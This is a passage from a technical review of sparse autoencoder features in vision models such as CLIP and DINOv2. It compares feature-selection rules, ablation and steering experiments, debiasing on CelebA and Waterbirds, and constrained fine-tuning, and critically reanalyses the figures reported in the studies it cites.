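**Measured effect** replaces the feature's response to pictures with its influence on the output. If $f_c$ is the score that the later layers give to class $c$, the average effect of removing feature $k$ is

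$$E_k(c) = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \big[\, f_c(h) - f_c(h - z_k d_k) \,\big] .$$

When the layer feeds directly into a linear classifier with weights $u_c$, this equals $\mu_k \,(u_c \cdot d_k)$. A feature can fire strongly on every waterbird and still have no effect if its direction $d_k$ is orthogonal to $u_c$.

### Two features for waterbirds

Suppose a researcher has 100 pictures of waterbirds and 100 of landbirds. Feature A fires on 90% of the waterbirds and 80% of the landbirds, with mean activations of 2.0 and 1.8. Feature B fires on 30% of the waterbirds and 2% of the landbirds, with mean activations of 0.6 and 0.04. Feature A might respond to feathers, and feature B to gulls.

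| Rule | Feature A | Feature B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean on waterbirds | 2.0 | 0.6 | A |
| $F_1$ | 0.67 | 0.45 | A |
| Difference of means | 0.20 | 0.56 | B |
| $F_{0.5}$ | 0.58 | 0.66 | B |
| Difference of means × firing frequency | 0.17 | 0.09 | A |
| Probe weight (on/off inputs, features independent within each class) | 0.81 | 3.04 | B |

When half the pictures belong to the class, $F_1$ gives a high score to any feature that is nearly always on. A feature that fired on all 200 pictures would score 0.67, so feature A's respectable $F_1$ does not show that it detects the class well. Used as a detector, A classifies 55% of the pictures correctly, and B classifies 64% correctly.

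Removing A affects nearly every waterbird, subtracting 2.0 on average, but it also subtracts an average of 1.8 from the landbirds, which the edit was meant to leave unchanged. Removing B leaves 98% of the landbirds unchanged, but also 70% of the waterbirds, so the model can still recognise most waterbirds as before. B is the better choice for a precise edit, though a researcher will need other features to cover the rest of the waterbirds. Neither feature describes what all waterbirds have in common, because B covers too few of them and A is too general.

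The ranking of A and B depends on how we correct for frequency. B stays first if we filter out features with a frequency below 1%, which keeps both, but A moves ahead if we multiply each feature's score by its frequency (85% for A and 16% for B). Both corrections aim to exclude features that hardly ever fire, but multiplication also penalises features that fire less often because they are specific.

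### From one feature to a group

Since B covers only part of the class, a researcher has to decide how many features to use. The matching-pursuit procedure of Klotz and colleagues adds features that cover pictures the earlier ones missed. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) instead requires several features to be on at once, which removes false alarms. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the $F_1$ for tench (a fish) rose from 0.446 with one feature of a ReLU SAE to 0.768 with five. The benefit depends on the SAE. With a ReLU SAE, 13 of the study's 15 concepts scored best with several features, but for 12 of the 15, the best score overall came from a single feature of a TopK SAE.

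To choose how many features to use, Baker ranks them, trains a classifier on the top $k$ to separate patches inside the object from patches outside it, and takes the smallest $k$, up to 64, that reaches 95% of the accuracy of a classifier that uses every feature. A binary search finds this $k$ without generating any images, so the method takes far less computation than a grid search over edited images.

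The accuracy target can be too lenient. If an object fills 10% of the patches, a classifier that always answers "outside" is right 90% of the time. If the full classifier reaches 94%, the target is 89.3%, and a classifier using one useless feature will meet it. Baker measures accuracy on a held-out 20% of the concept's images, but all of the images were already used to rank the features, so the test isn't fully independent.

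Choosing only the top-ranked features may also miss useful ones. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared several steering methods and tasks and found that the features with the highest statistical scores were not the best set for steering. Features whose directions resembled a probe's direction often steered about as well, even when their scores were lower. This can happen when the SAE splits one concept among several features, each of which fires on only some instances of the concept.

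### A comparison on a debiasing task

Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, compared three selection rules on the same task, which was to remove gender from CLIP's image vectors. Their method, Select-and-Project, uses an SAE with 16,384 features and picks 16 of them by probe weights, text similarity or Stylist. Stylist came from work on detecting unfamiliar data. It ranks a feature by how far its distribution of values differs between groups:

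$$\text{score}_k = \text{average over pairs } (a,b) \text{ of } W\big(P_k^a, P_k^b\big) ,$$

where $P_k^a$ is the distribution of the feature's scores, before the sparsity rule, on group $a$. The Wasserstein distance $W$ is the average distance by which values must move to turn one distribution into the other. It detects differences that leave the means equal, such as a feature that is moderate on all men but either very high or very low on women.

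They tested five ways of removing the selected features. One subtracts the features' contributions from the vector. Another projects out all 16 encoder rows. A third trains a classifier to predict gender from the 16 features, adds up the encoder rows in proportion to its weights $w_k$, and projects out the single resulting axis $v$:

$$v = \sum_{k \in S} w_k e_k , \qquad x' = x - \frac{v \cdot x}{v \cdot v}\, v .$$

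The other two are versions of these projections that use the features' decoder directions instead of their encoder rows.

The tests on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, used two measures. The first is the KL divergence between the gender mix of the top 500 search results and that of the dataset, which is 0 when the mixes are equal. The second is how well hair colour can still be predicted for the worst-served group, where 0.5 is chance. Without debiasing, the values were 0.114 and 0.755. The table gives KL divergence first and hair-colour performance second. It leaves out the two decoder projections, which had higher KL divergences with Stylist than their encoder counterparts.

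| Selection rule | Subtract contributions | Project out 16 encoder rows | Project out one axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 0.101 / 0.748 | 0.165 / 0.744 | 0.123 / 0.753 |
| Probe weights | 0.260 / 0.521 | 0.056 / 0.632 | 0.104 / 0.751 |
| Stylist | 0.061 / 0.528 | 0.035 / 0.629 | 0.079 / 0.752 |

Stylist had the best KL divergence with every removal method, but the lowest value, 0.035, came with a large loss of information about hair. Bărbălau and colleagues attribute the loss to the SAE learning features closer to "male person" and "female person" than to "male" and "female", so that removing both also removes what people have in common. The single axis avoids this because the classifier gives the two kinds of feature opposite signs, so the shared part cancels.

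The main result is a 3.2-fold improvement in KL divergence over regular SAE use, from 0.260 to 0.079, but this comparison changes both the selection rule and the removal method. When Stylist selects the features for both methods, subtraction has a lower KL divergence than projection (0.061 against 0.079), while projection preserves the hair information. The 0.260 figure is also unstable, with a reported spread of ±0.154 across five splits of the data.

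The ranking of the rules didn't carry over to FairFace, a set of faces balanced by race, gender and age. There, projecting out the encoder rows reduced the KL divergence from 0.130 to 0.042 with probe weights and to 0.048 with Stylist. Text similarity raised it to 0.346. Bărbălau and colleagues conclude that no rule is best everywhere and that text similarity fails to find the relevant features. That is slightly harsh for CelebA, where subtraction with text similarity reduced the bias a little and removed almost no information about hair.

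The SAE itself seems to have helped, since a gender direction trained on CLIP's vectors without one gave a KL divergence of 0.146, worse than no debiasing. Restricting the direction to 16 selected features may keep it from fitting accidental correlations in the training photographs. A direction built from 16 random features would test whether the selection or just the smaller number of free parameters made the difference, but the reported comparisons don't include one.

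### Features that respond and features that act

All three of those rules look at how features respond to pictures. In language models, the features that respond most clearly to a concept are often not the ones that produce it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature two scores. Both start from the 20 words that the feature's decoder direction promotes most when the model's output layer reads it directly. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest-activating words that are on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on a neutral prompt and take the best-ranked word on the list, with rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$:

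$$S_{\text{out}} = \Big[\Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p\Big]_{\text{amplified}} - \Big[\Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p\Big]_{\text{original}} .$$

In two Gemma 2 models, features with high input scores were mainly in early layers and features with high output scores were mainly in late ones. Few features scored high on both. One feature that fired on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing a phrase that began with "primary".

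Arad and colleagues then discarded features with low output scores. The average number of concept words in the steered text rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4, while discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. This test is partly circular, because it counts words from the same list that defines the output score. On AxBench, a more independent steering benchmark by another group, the score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in a later layer.

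The reported gain of two to three times from filtering features uses AxBench's SAE results as the baseline, and these are lower than the paper's own results for unfiltered features. Compared with those unfiltered features, the gains are 1.9 and 1.2 times. Filtering also raises the average by dropping features that steer badly, which doesn't help a researcher whose concept has no better feature. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

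Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for vision in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on CLIP's image encoder. They named each feature by comparing its activity over many pictures with CLIP's scores for 1,197 concept names and choosing the closest match. The strength of that match was the feature's interpretability score. To measure steerability, they set the feature to a high value on a white image, asked LLaVA for a one-word description, and measured how close that word was in meaning to the feature's name.

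| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low interpretability | 36.26% | 25.03% |
| High interpretability | 19.87% | 18.84% |

Kulkarni and colleagues used the average scores as cutoffs, so their finding that only 19% of features are both interpretable and steerable partly reflects that choice. The relation between the two scores is more informative. If they were unrelated, about 17% of the features would be high on both. Among the interpretable features, 49% were steerable, compared with 41% of the others, so a clear name barely helps predict whether a feature can control the output. A wrong name could weaken the relation, though, because steerability also depends on the name.

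To fix this, the researchers keep the 30,000 features with the highest sum of the two scores, delete the rest, and add new units trained to match concepts the user has listed. On a 0-to-1 scale, average interpretability was 0.154 for the original features, 0.238 for the kept features and 0.323 for the new units. Average steerability on the white image was 0.203, 0.252 and 0.219 for the same three groups. The kept features were selected by these scores, so their higher averages are expected. The new units are a clearer gain, though their concepts come from the user's list and not from the vision model.

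The new units are needed because a dictionary may lack the concept a researcher wants. Of the 1,197 concepts, 96% were used to name at least one feature, but the share was only 55% to 73% for two larger ImageNet lists and 28% for 20,000 common English words. The low figures overstate the gaps, because each feature gets only one name and a word can go unused when a near-synonym is chosen instead. The 96% figure may overstate coverage, because there are about 55 features per name and the closest name can still be a poor match. Any ranking rule returns a top feature, even for a concept the SAE doesn't represent.

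### Local and global features

Two features with the same name may use different parts of the picture. One "dog" feature could respond to a patch of fur and another to evidence from the whole scene. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, call this a feature's information scope and measure it by cutting two overlapping squares from a picture, one patch apart. The shared patches have identical pixels but slightly different surroundings, so a local feature should stay active on the same patches in both squares.

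For each feature, they turn its activity over the shared patches into a distribution, $M_1$ for one crop and $M_2$ for the other. The Contextual Dependency Score (CDS) is the distance that the activity moves, averaged over the feature's five strongest pictures:

$$\text{CDS}_k = \text{average of } \frac{\text{EMD}(M_1, M_2)}{D} ,$$

where EMD is the Wasserstein distance on the grid of patches and $D$ is the grid's diagonal. In three CLIP encoders most features had low scores. Between 15% and 32% were above a cut-off that Ro and colleagues set for each model where a separate group of high scores began.

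The high-scoring features fire mainly on outlier tokens, which are patch tokens of unusually large magnitude. Vision transformers often place these tokens in empty background and use them to store information about the whole image. A researcher who selects features by location, looking inside an object's outline as Baker does, will therefore tend to miss global features, because they may fire on a patch of sky.

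Ro and colleagues removed each group and trained linear classifiers on what remained:

| CLIP encoder | Test | Original | Global features removed | Local features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | ImageNet accuracy | 74.8 | 75.5 | 64.9 |
| B/16 | Segmentation quality | 25.9 | 26.0 | 11.7 |
| L/14, 336 pixels | ImageNet accuracy | 80.7 | 82.1 | 82.9 |
| L/14, 336 pixels | Segmentation quality | 24.9 | 24.0 | 15.5 |

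Local features are clearly important for segmentation, which labels every pixel. The classification results are less consistent, since removing either group helped the larger model. The B/16 model had 17,329 local features and 7,247 global ones, so removing the local ones takes away much more of the dictionary. Removing random groups of the same sizes would show how much of the damage comes from scope rather than size. For a task that depends on position, checking scope still makes sense before choosing between two features with the same name.

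### Matches that arise by chance

*Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE features to choose training pictures, and treats rare features as more valuable. It defines a feature's rarity as one divided by the number of pictures on which the feature fires, and a picture's diversity score as the sum of the rarities of its active features. A feature that fires on only one picture adds as much to that picture's score as a hundred features that each fire on a hundred pictures. The method trained classifiers more than twice as fast without losing accuracy. Because it also favours pictures with common features and penalises reuse, this result doesn't establish that the rare features mean anything.

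Rare features are the most likely to match a label by accident. If 10,000 features each fired on five of the 200 bird pictures at random, each would have a 3% chance of firing only on waterbirds, so about 300 would appear perfectly selective. Their $F_{0.5}$ would be only 0.21, because they miss 95 waterbirds, but a researcher who judged features by the pictures that activate them most strongly would not notice the misses. Overlap scores give less protection when the label is rare too. If a label applies to ten of 1,000 pictures, about nine of the 10,000 random features will fire on two or more of those ten, which gives an $F_1$ of at least 0.27.

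A search of 65,536 features would be unlikely to produce Feature B by luck. It fires on 32 pictures, 30 of them waterbirds, and the chance of such a split is below one in a million. Feature A's preference for waterbirds could be luck, because about 4% of features that fire at random on 85% of the pictures would favour waterbirds at least as much.

Testing on held-out pictures removes most accidental matches. If the 300 features that matched by chance each fire on five pictures in a fresh set of 200, about nine will again fire only on waterbirds, and a third set would probably eliminate those. The fresh set must not be used to rank the features, and it must be large enough for rare features to fire several times, or the test will reject real features along with the accidental ones.

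Random baselines estimate how high a feature can score by chance. A researcher can shuffle the labels, search the whole dictionary again, record the best score, and repeat this many times. A real feature should beat nearly all of those best scores, not just the score of an average random feature. Klotz and colleagues use an untrained SAE of the same size for a similar purpose.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a method called knockoffs, which gives every feature a synthetic copy. The copies have the same correlations as the originals but carry no extra information about the label. A classifier trained on both assigns an importance $Z_k$ to the feature and $\tilde Z_k$ to its copy. If the feature is irrelevant, the difference $W_k = Z_k - \tilde Z_k$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the large negative differences reveal how many of the large positive ones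 are luck. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below $q$, the researcher selects features with $W_k \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest positive threshold for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{k : W_k \leq -\tau\}}{\#\{k : W_k \geq \tau\}} \leq q .$$

With 60 features above $\tau$ and five below $-\tau$, for example, the estimate is (5 + 1)/60, or 10%. The guarantee holds only if the copies accurately imitate the features. A standard construction draws the copies from a Gaussian distribution, which is a poor model of coefficients that are zero on most pictures and never negative. A "real" feature here is one associated with the label, and the vision model may not use it.

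A feature can match a label because it responds to an object's usual surroundings instead of the object itself. For example, a water feature can match the waterbird label in a dataset where nearly all the waterbirds are in front of water. Held-out photographs and random baselines can't reveal this problem. Detecting it requires pictures that separate the object from its usual surroundings, like the edited pairs of Klotz and colleagues.

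## What happens when selected features are removed or amplified

A feature that ranks first for "blond hair" or "graffiti" may still have little effect on the model's output when edited. To test this, researchers change the feature's coefficient, run the later layers on the result and compare the new output with the original. Such edits have changed classifications, segmentation maps and generated text in the expected direction. In the few experiments that also edited neurons, the neuron edits worked less well. Hardly anyone has tried computing a direction for a known concept from labelled images and editing that instead.

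### Ablation, clamping and addition

The experiments use three kinds of edit, each of which moves the activation vector $h$ along the decoder direction $d_k$ of the chosen feature. The feature's coefficient on the image is $z_k$.

| Edit | New activation vector | Change where the feature is off |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | $h - z_k d_k$ | none |
| Clamping to a value $c$ | $h + (c - z_k)\, d_k$ | $c\, d_k$ |
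| Addition with strength $\alpha$ | $h + \alpha\, d_k$ | $\alpha\, d_k$ |

Ablation clamps a feature's coefficient to zero, so it removes only as much of a concept as the SAE detected. Clamping to a positive value gives every picture the same coefficient, which erases differences in how strongly pictures show the concept. Addition keeps those differences because it shifts every picture by the same amount. SAE coefficients are normally zero or positive, so clamping to a negative value goes beyond removal and sets a coefficient that no real picture has.

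### Keeping or discarding the remainder

All three formulas leave the remainder $\varepsilon = h - \hat h$ in place. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, edit CLIP and DINOv2 this way. Pach and colleagues instead pass only the edited reconstruction on to LLaVA. If $z'_k$ is the new coefficient, the later layers then receive

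$$\hat h' = \hat h + (z'_k - z_k)\, d_k = h' - \varepsilon ,$$

where $h'$ is the vector that the first method would produce. The change in the model's output $f$ now has two parts:

$$f(\hat h') - f(h) = \big(f(\hat h') - f(\hat h)\big) + \big(f(\hat h) - f(h)\big) .$$

Only the first bracket is the effect of the edit. The second is the effect of replacing the layer's activations with their reconstruction, which occurs even without an edit. A fair baseline is therefore the model running on the unedited reconstruction.

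The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct can be large. Suppose an SAE explains 67% of the variance with 20 active features, and the features are orthogonal and contribute equally. Each feature's contribution is then about 0.18 times as long as a typical activation vector, measured from the mean, and the unreconstructed part is about 0.57 times as long. Discarding that part changes the vector about three times as much as ablating one feature.

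In the two-neuron layer, as shown earlier, ablation with the ReLU SAE leaves a cat readout of 0.28 for a cat alone and changes nothing for the cat on grass. Replacing the layer's activations with the edited reconstruction lowers the first readout to zero, but it also turns the cat on grass into $(0, 0)$, erasing both the cat and the grass. Replacement looks cleaner only because it also deletes everything the SAE missed.

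### Birds and sand

Stevens and colleagues trained a ReLU SAE with 24,576 features on patch tokens from layer 11 of a 12-layer CLIP encoder. They also trained a linear classifier on CLIP's output, which recognised 200 bird species with 79.9% accuracy. When a user marks part of a picture, an interface shows example pictures for the features most active there. For a blue jay's wing, the examples suggested that one feature represented blue feathers. Suppressing that feature changed the classifier's prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage.

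Three more edits worked the same way. Suppressing a feature for yellow feathers changed the model's prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, which has a gray chest. Suppressing a feature for a black necklace pattern changed a prediction of Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler, and suppressing one for red feathers changed purple finch to field sparrow.

Stevens and colleagues also edited DINOv2, with a linear classifier that labels each image patch. Suppressing a sand feature on every patch changed the labels of the sandy patches to "earth, ground" and "water", while the other patches kept their labels. They infer that the features are independent in practice even though their directions aren't exactly orthogonal. But ablating a feature changes nothing on patches where it is off, so ablating one that fires only on sand would leave the sky and tree labels mostly unchanged, however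 much its direction overlapped with the directions of sky and tree features.

These examples are single pictures chosen through an interactive tool. Stevens and colleagues don't report how often suppressing a colour feature produces the expected species, and they didn't try editing neurons or using directions from a difference of means or a linear probe. Shifting the activations by the average difference between patches with blue and brown feathers might have changed the prediction from blue jay to nutcracker just as well.

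### Hair colour and backgrounds

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of ablating features on whole datasets and compares it with editing neurons. In CelebA, CLIP has to classify the gender of a face, and blond hair misleads it. In Waterbirds, it has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images where the birds have been pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The measure is worst-group accuracy, which is CLIP's accuracy on the combination of class and misleading attribute where it does worst.

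They ablated every feature whose average activation was higher by at least $\tau$ when the misleading attribute was present. They chose $\tau$ on validation images using two criteria. The strict one maximised both overall and worst-group accuracy, while the relaxed one allowed the other groups to lose up to 4% to improve the worst group. They applied the same procedure to neurons. The table gives worst-group accuracy in the best layer.

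| Dataset and condition | No edit | Neurons ablated | SAE features ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, strict | 77.78 | 78.89 | 81.11 |
| CelebA, relaxed | 77.78 | 80.56 | 86.67 |
| Waterbirds, strict | 22.43 | 22.43 | 24.61 |
| Waterbirds, relaxed | 22.43 | 22.43 | 36.60 |

Ablating random features left accuracy at or near its starting value, so the choice of features matters. This result also suggests that Joseph and colleagues kept the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, because using the reconstruction alone would probably have changed at least a few predictions.

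The strict gains are small. The CelebA worst-group figures are all multiples of 1/180, so the group probably has 180 photographs, and the gain from 77.78 to 81.11 is six of them. The relaxed gain is more convincing, at 16 photographs compared with five for neurons. Choosing the best of up to five SAEs in each layer favored the SAE results, but this hardly matters, because the ReLU SAE alone reaches 80.56 in the first row and matches the table in the other three. On Waterbirds, CLIP still misclassifies nearly two thirds of the worst group after the best edit.

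Setting neurons to zero may also be an unfair test of them. Zero is the normal value of an SAE feature that is usually off, but a neuron in the residual stream can have an average far from zero, so zeroing it creates an unusual activation. Replacing the neuron's value with its average over non-blond photographs would avoid this. On Waterbirds, accuracy after the neuron search equals the starting accuracy in all 12 layers, probably because the search found no set of neurons worth removing.

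Joseph and colleagues didn't test a difference-of-means or probe direction, although they could have. Their selection rule already compares pictures with and without blond hair. Subtracting one group's average activation vector from the other's gives a blond direction, which can be projected out without an SAE.

### Written words

A typographic attack is a word written on a picture to mislead the model, such as "tiger" on a photograph of something else. To defend CLIP, Joseph and colleagues selected last-layer features that were more active on attacked pictures, then added features whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with at least one of the selected features. They removed 495 of the 49,152 features, which lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Defense-Prefix, the rival method, inserts a learned token before the class name and leaves the image encoder unchanged.

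| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| SAE features ablated | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Joseph and colleagues claim state-of-the-art performance, but ablation alone beats Defense-Prefix on only one dataset, by 0.01. Combining the two methods clearly improves on Defense-Prefix only on the last dataset. The edit is also broad, since 495 directions could span most of a 768-neuron layer, although each picture loses only the directions active on it. Joseph and colleagues report no neuron or probe edit for this task, so it isn't clear whether the defence needed an SAE.

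### Graffiti on freight cars

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) looks for misleading features inside a model's decision, rather than starting from concepts named in advance, such as hair colour or written words. The study trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of every layer of a vision transformer that classifies ImageNet pictures. For a single picture, it used gradients to estimate how much each feature affects the class score through features in the next layer, and kept the three most important features per layer. In the resulting circuit for "freight car", one feature responds to graffiti, which often appears on freight cars in ImageNet but doesn't make something a freight car.

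For seven ImageNet classes that earlier work had found to have such correlations, a person picked out the misleading feature in this way from one picture per class. The study then ablated that feature and measured how often a picture of the class scores higher than a picture with only the misleading element. The average rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 0.849 to 0.848. SpuFix, an existing method that analyses the whole training set of each class, reached 0.917 with the same accuracy, so ablating one feature per class achieved about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement.

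The accuracy figure is a poor measure of the effect on the seven classes. A drop of 0.001 is about 50 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, and the seven classes have only 350 in total, so they could have lost a noticeable share of their accuracy. The experiment also doesn't include a neuron edit or a difference-of-means or probe direction for comparison.

The study compares neurons with features as parts of a circuit. It keeps the selected units, sets the others to their median values and measures how much of the class score remains. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, the supervised transformer kept 94.1% with features and 61.4% with neurons. For DINOv2 the figures were 85.1% and 42.8%, and for CLIP 82.3% and 32.4%. Sparsity accounts for some of this difference. Most SAE features are already at their median of zero, so setting the unselected units to their medians changes few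 features but nearly all neurons. A feature circuit, unlike a neuron circuit, can also include the SAE's entire reconstruction error as one unit.

### Amplifying features in CLIP

To measure steerability, Joseph and colleagues clamped one feature at a time to 150 on all tokens and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. If $P_x(v)$ is the probability of word $v$ for picture $x$ before the edit and $\tilde P_x(v)$ the probability after it, the score is

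$$S_k = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \sum_v \big(\tilde P_x(v) - P_x(v)\big)^2 .$$

A feature that moves all the probability onto one new word scores about 1, and one that spreads it evenly over $n$ words scores about $1/n$. The cutoff for "steerable" was 0.1, which corresponds to an even spread over ten words. The words don't have to be related, so a feature that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would pass easily.

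Of 12,000 features in the last layer, 1,322 (11%) were steerable, and about 100, including one for dragons, moved nearly all the probability to one word. Another feature, labelled "apache", spread its effect over words related to helicopters. The share of steerable features depends heavily on how "steerable" is defined. Kulkarni and colleagues used a different definition and counted 44% of their features as steerable.

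Neurons were steerable about as often as features. The claimed advantage of the SAE is coverage. In samples of 25% of each, features gave access to about 550 words and neurons to about 50. But those samples contained 12,288 features and only 192 neurons. The SAE sample was 64 times as large and reached about 11 times as many words, so each neuron covered more words on average. Showing that the SAE finds better directions, not just more of them, would require a comparison with 12,288 other directions, such as random combinations of neurons.

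### Amplifying features in models that write or draw

LLaVA 1.5 receives its patch tokens from CLIP, so an edit in CLIP can change what LLaVA writes. Pach and colleagues clamped features of a Matryoshka SAE in layer 22 of CLIP without changing the language model. When they showed LLaVA a white image and asked for a short love poem, raising a pencil feature gradually turned the poem into one about pencils. Setting features to negative values suppressed objects. As they lowered a knife feature on a picture of a cutting board, LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and then stopped mentioning them, but still described the strawberries.

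To measure the effect of steering, researchers clamped each of the first 1,000 features to 100 and asked LLaVA to describe a white image in one word. They then used CLIP to compare each word with the pictures that most activated the feature. The average similarity was 0.212 without steering and 0.259 with it. For comparison, pictures of ImageNet classes had a similarity of 0.283 to their own class names and 0.185 to random ones. A test with ten features on 1,000 ImageNet pictures gave a similar increase, from 0.211 to 0.263.

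The effect is clear, but these features may not be typical, because a Matryoshka SAE puts its broadest features first, and broad concepts are probably easier to express in one word. Pach and colleagues also didn't steer with neurons, difference-of-means directions or probes.

Olson and colleagues steered the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 by adding features to the output of its text encoder. They kept the features that responded to nouns, adjectives and adverbs in captions, which were about 10% of the total. A vision-language model compared steered and unsteered images to give each feature a name, such as "elderly", "sunglasses" or "anime". Steered images had a CLIP similarity of 0.216 to the original prompt and 0.228 to the prompt with the feature's name added.

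Olson and colleagues take this increase as validation, but adding the same word to the prompt might also raise the score of an unsteered image, and they don't report that comparison. Similarity to the original prompt fell from 0.264 to 0.216, a drop four times as large as the increase. They also didn't compare the results with steering in any other direction or with writing "elderly" in the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has three text encoders, was much harder to steer. In both models the SAE describes text, so the results provide little evidence about visual features.

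### The strength of an edit

Ablation has a natural strength, which is the coefficient the feature had on the picture. Amplification doesn't, so the researcher has to choose one. If $h$ has length $H$ and is orthogonal to $d_k$, then after adding $\alpha d_k$ the cosine between the activation vector and the feature's direction is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{H^2 + \alpha^2}} .$$

If a token's activation has norm $H$ and is orthogonal to a feature's unit decoder direction, adding $\alpha$ times that direction gives an activation whose cosine similarity with the direction is 0.71 when $\alpha = H$, 0.95 when $\alpha = 3H$ and 0.995 when $\alpha = 10H$. Vision transformers rescale each token before using it, so at high strengths the later layers receive almost nothing except the feature's direction. That would explain why Joseph and colleagues saw no further change above a strength of 150. In CLIP's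 last layer, only a rescaling and a linear projection remain before the output. A steerability score measured there mostly reflects which words have text vectors close to the decoder direction, so it could be high even for a direction that no image activates strongly.

Strength also affects how precise an edit looks. In the two-neuron layer, adding the cat direction with strength $\alpha$ to an empty picture raises the car readout by $0.28\alpha$. If the later layers detect a car whenever this readout exceeds 0.5, the edit causes a false car detection at strength 2 but not at strength 1.

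Comparing two methods at the same nominal strength can therefore favour the weaker one. Suppose that at strength 10, method A puts the concept into 60% of the outputs and damages 20% of them, while method B puts it into 30% and damages 5%. B seems more precise, but at strength 20 it might also reach 60% and damage 25%. A fair comparison varies the strength of each method and compares the damage at equal success. None of the amplification experiments above did this. In ablation, the number of features removed plays a similar role to strength. On CelebA, choosing that number under the relaxed condition instead of the strict one raised the best worst-group accuracy from 81.11 to 86.67, which is more than the entire gain from ablation under the strict condition.

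### Features as classifier inputs and training constraints

Olson and colleagues compared a classifier that used SAE features as inputs with the natural baseline, a linear probe on the raw activations. With DINOv2, SAE features improved accuracy from 75.0% to 75.5% on new photographs, from 62.2% to 63.4% on sketches, and from 58.2% to 61.8% on photographs selected for being difficult. But the large loss on the artistic renditions described earlier outweighs these gains.

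| Encoder | Raw activations, average of four tests | SAE features, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 67.6 | 66.7 |
| CLIP | 55.8 | 55.4 |
| ResNet | 32.4 | 29.4 |

The average fell for all three encoders, which contradicts the paper's claim that SAE features improve generalisation to new kinds of pictures. The gains on individual tests could be real. The larger number of inputs probably doesn't explain them, because SAEs trained without a sparsity penalty gave about the same accuracy as the raw activations. But Olson and colleagues didn't tune the classifiers trained on raw activations, and they acknowledge that tuning might raise those classifiers' scores.

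Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, use features to limit what fine-tuning can change. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet improves its accuracy there but often makes it worse on other kinds of pictures. Let $r^0$ and $r$ be CLIP's output vectors for a picture before and after fine-tuning, $s^0$ and $s$ their coefficients in an SAE with $m$ features trained on the original model, and $D$ the matrix of decoder directions. The training loss is

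$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_1 \big\| (r - r^0) - D(s - s^0) \big\|_2^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{m} \sum_{k:\, s^0_k = 0} |s_k| .$$

The second term penalises changes the dictionary can't express. The third penalises activating features that were off in the original model, so fine-tuning mostly has to reweight features that were already active for the image. For example, the original CLIP misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner, and its schooner feature was stronger than its pirate-ship feature. After fine-tuning, the pirate-ship feature was stronger and the model classified the image correctly.

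Unlike most of the work above, this study tried simpler alternatives, which either penalise the change in CLIP's output directly or restrict it to a small subspace found by principal component analysis (PCA). The averages cover the same four kinds of shifted pictures as before.

| Fine-tuning method | ImageNet accuracy | Average of four shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 81.3 | 59.1 |
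| L1 penalty on raw neurons | 82.8 | 64.3 |
| L2 penalty | 82.8 | 64.5 |
| PCA subspace | 82.6 | 64.5 |
| SAE features | 82.9 | 64.6 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from keeping the output close to the original, whatever units are used. Morelli and colleagues call the gain from SAE features over direct penalties marginal. The gain was larger on iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera pictures that the original CLIP handles badly, where SAE features scored 38.1 on new camera sites and the L2 penalty scored 34.7. The SAE score varied by 1.6 between runs. The two methods tied on satellite pictures.

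They also argue that the SAE makes fine-tuning easier to control. The fine-tuned model kept 78% of the original features, compared with 67% under the L2 penalty, but the loss explicitly rewards keeping them.

### Known and unknown concepts

Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for such mixed results in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. They argue that SAEs tend to disappoint when researchers want to detect or change a concept they already know, but tend to succeed when researchers want to find out which concepts matter. This makes sense because labelled examples of a known concept let a method optimise for that concept directly, while an SAE learns its directions from reconstruction alone and may not have one that fits. An SAE also needs no labels, so it can find concepts that researchers haven't thought to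 label.

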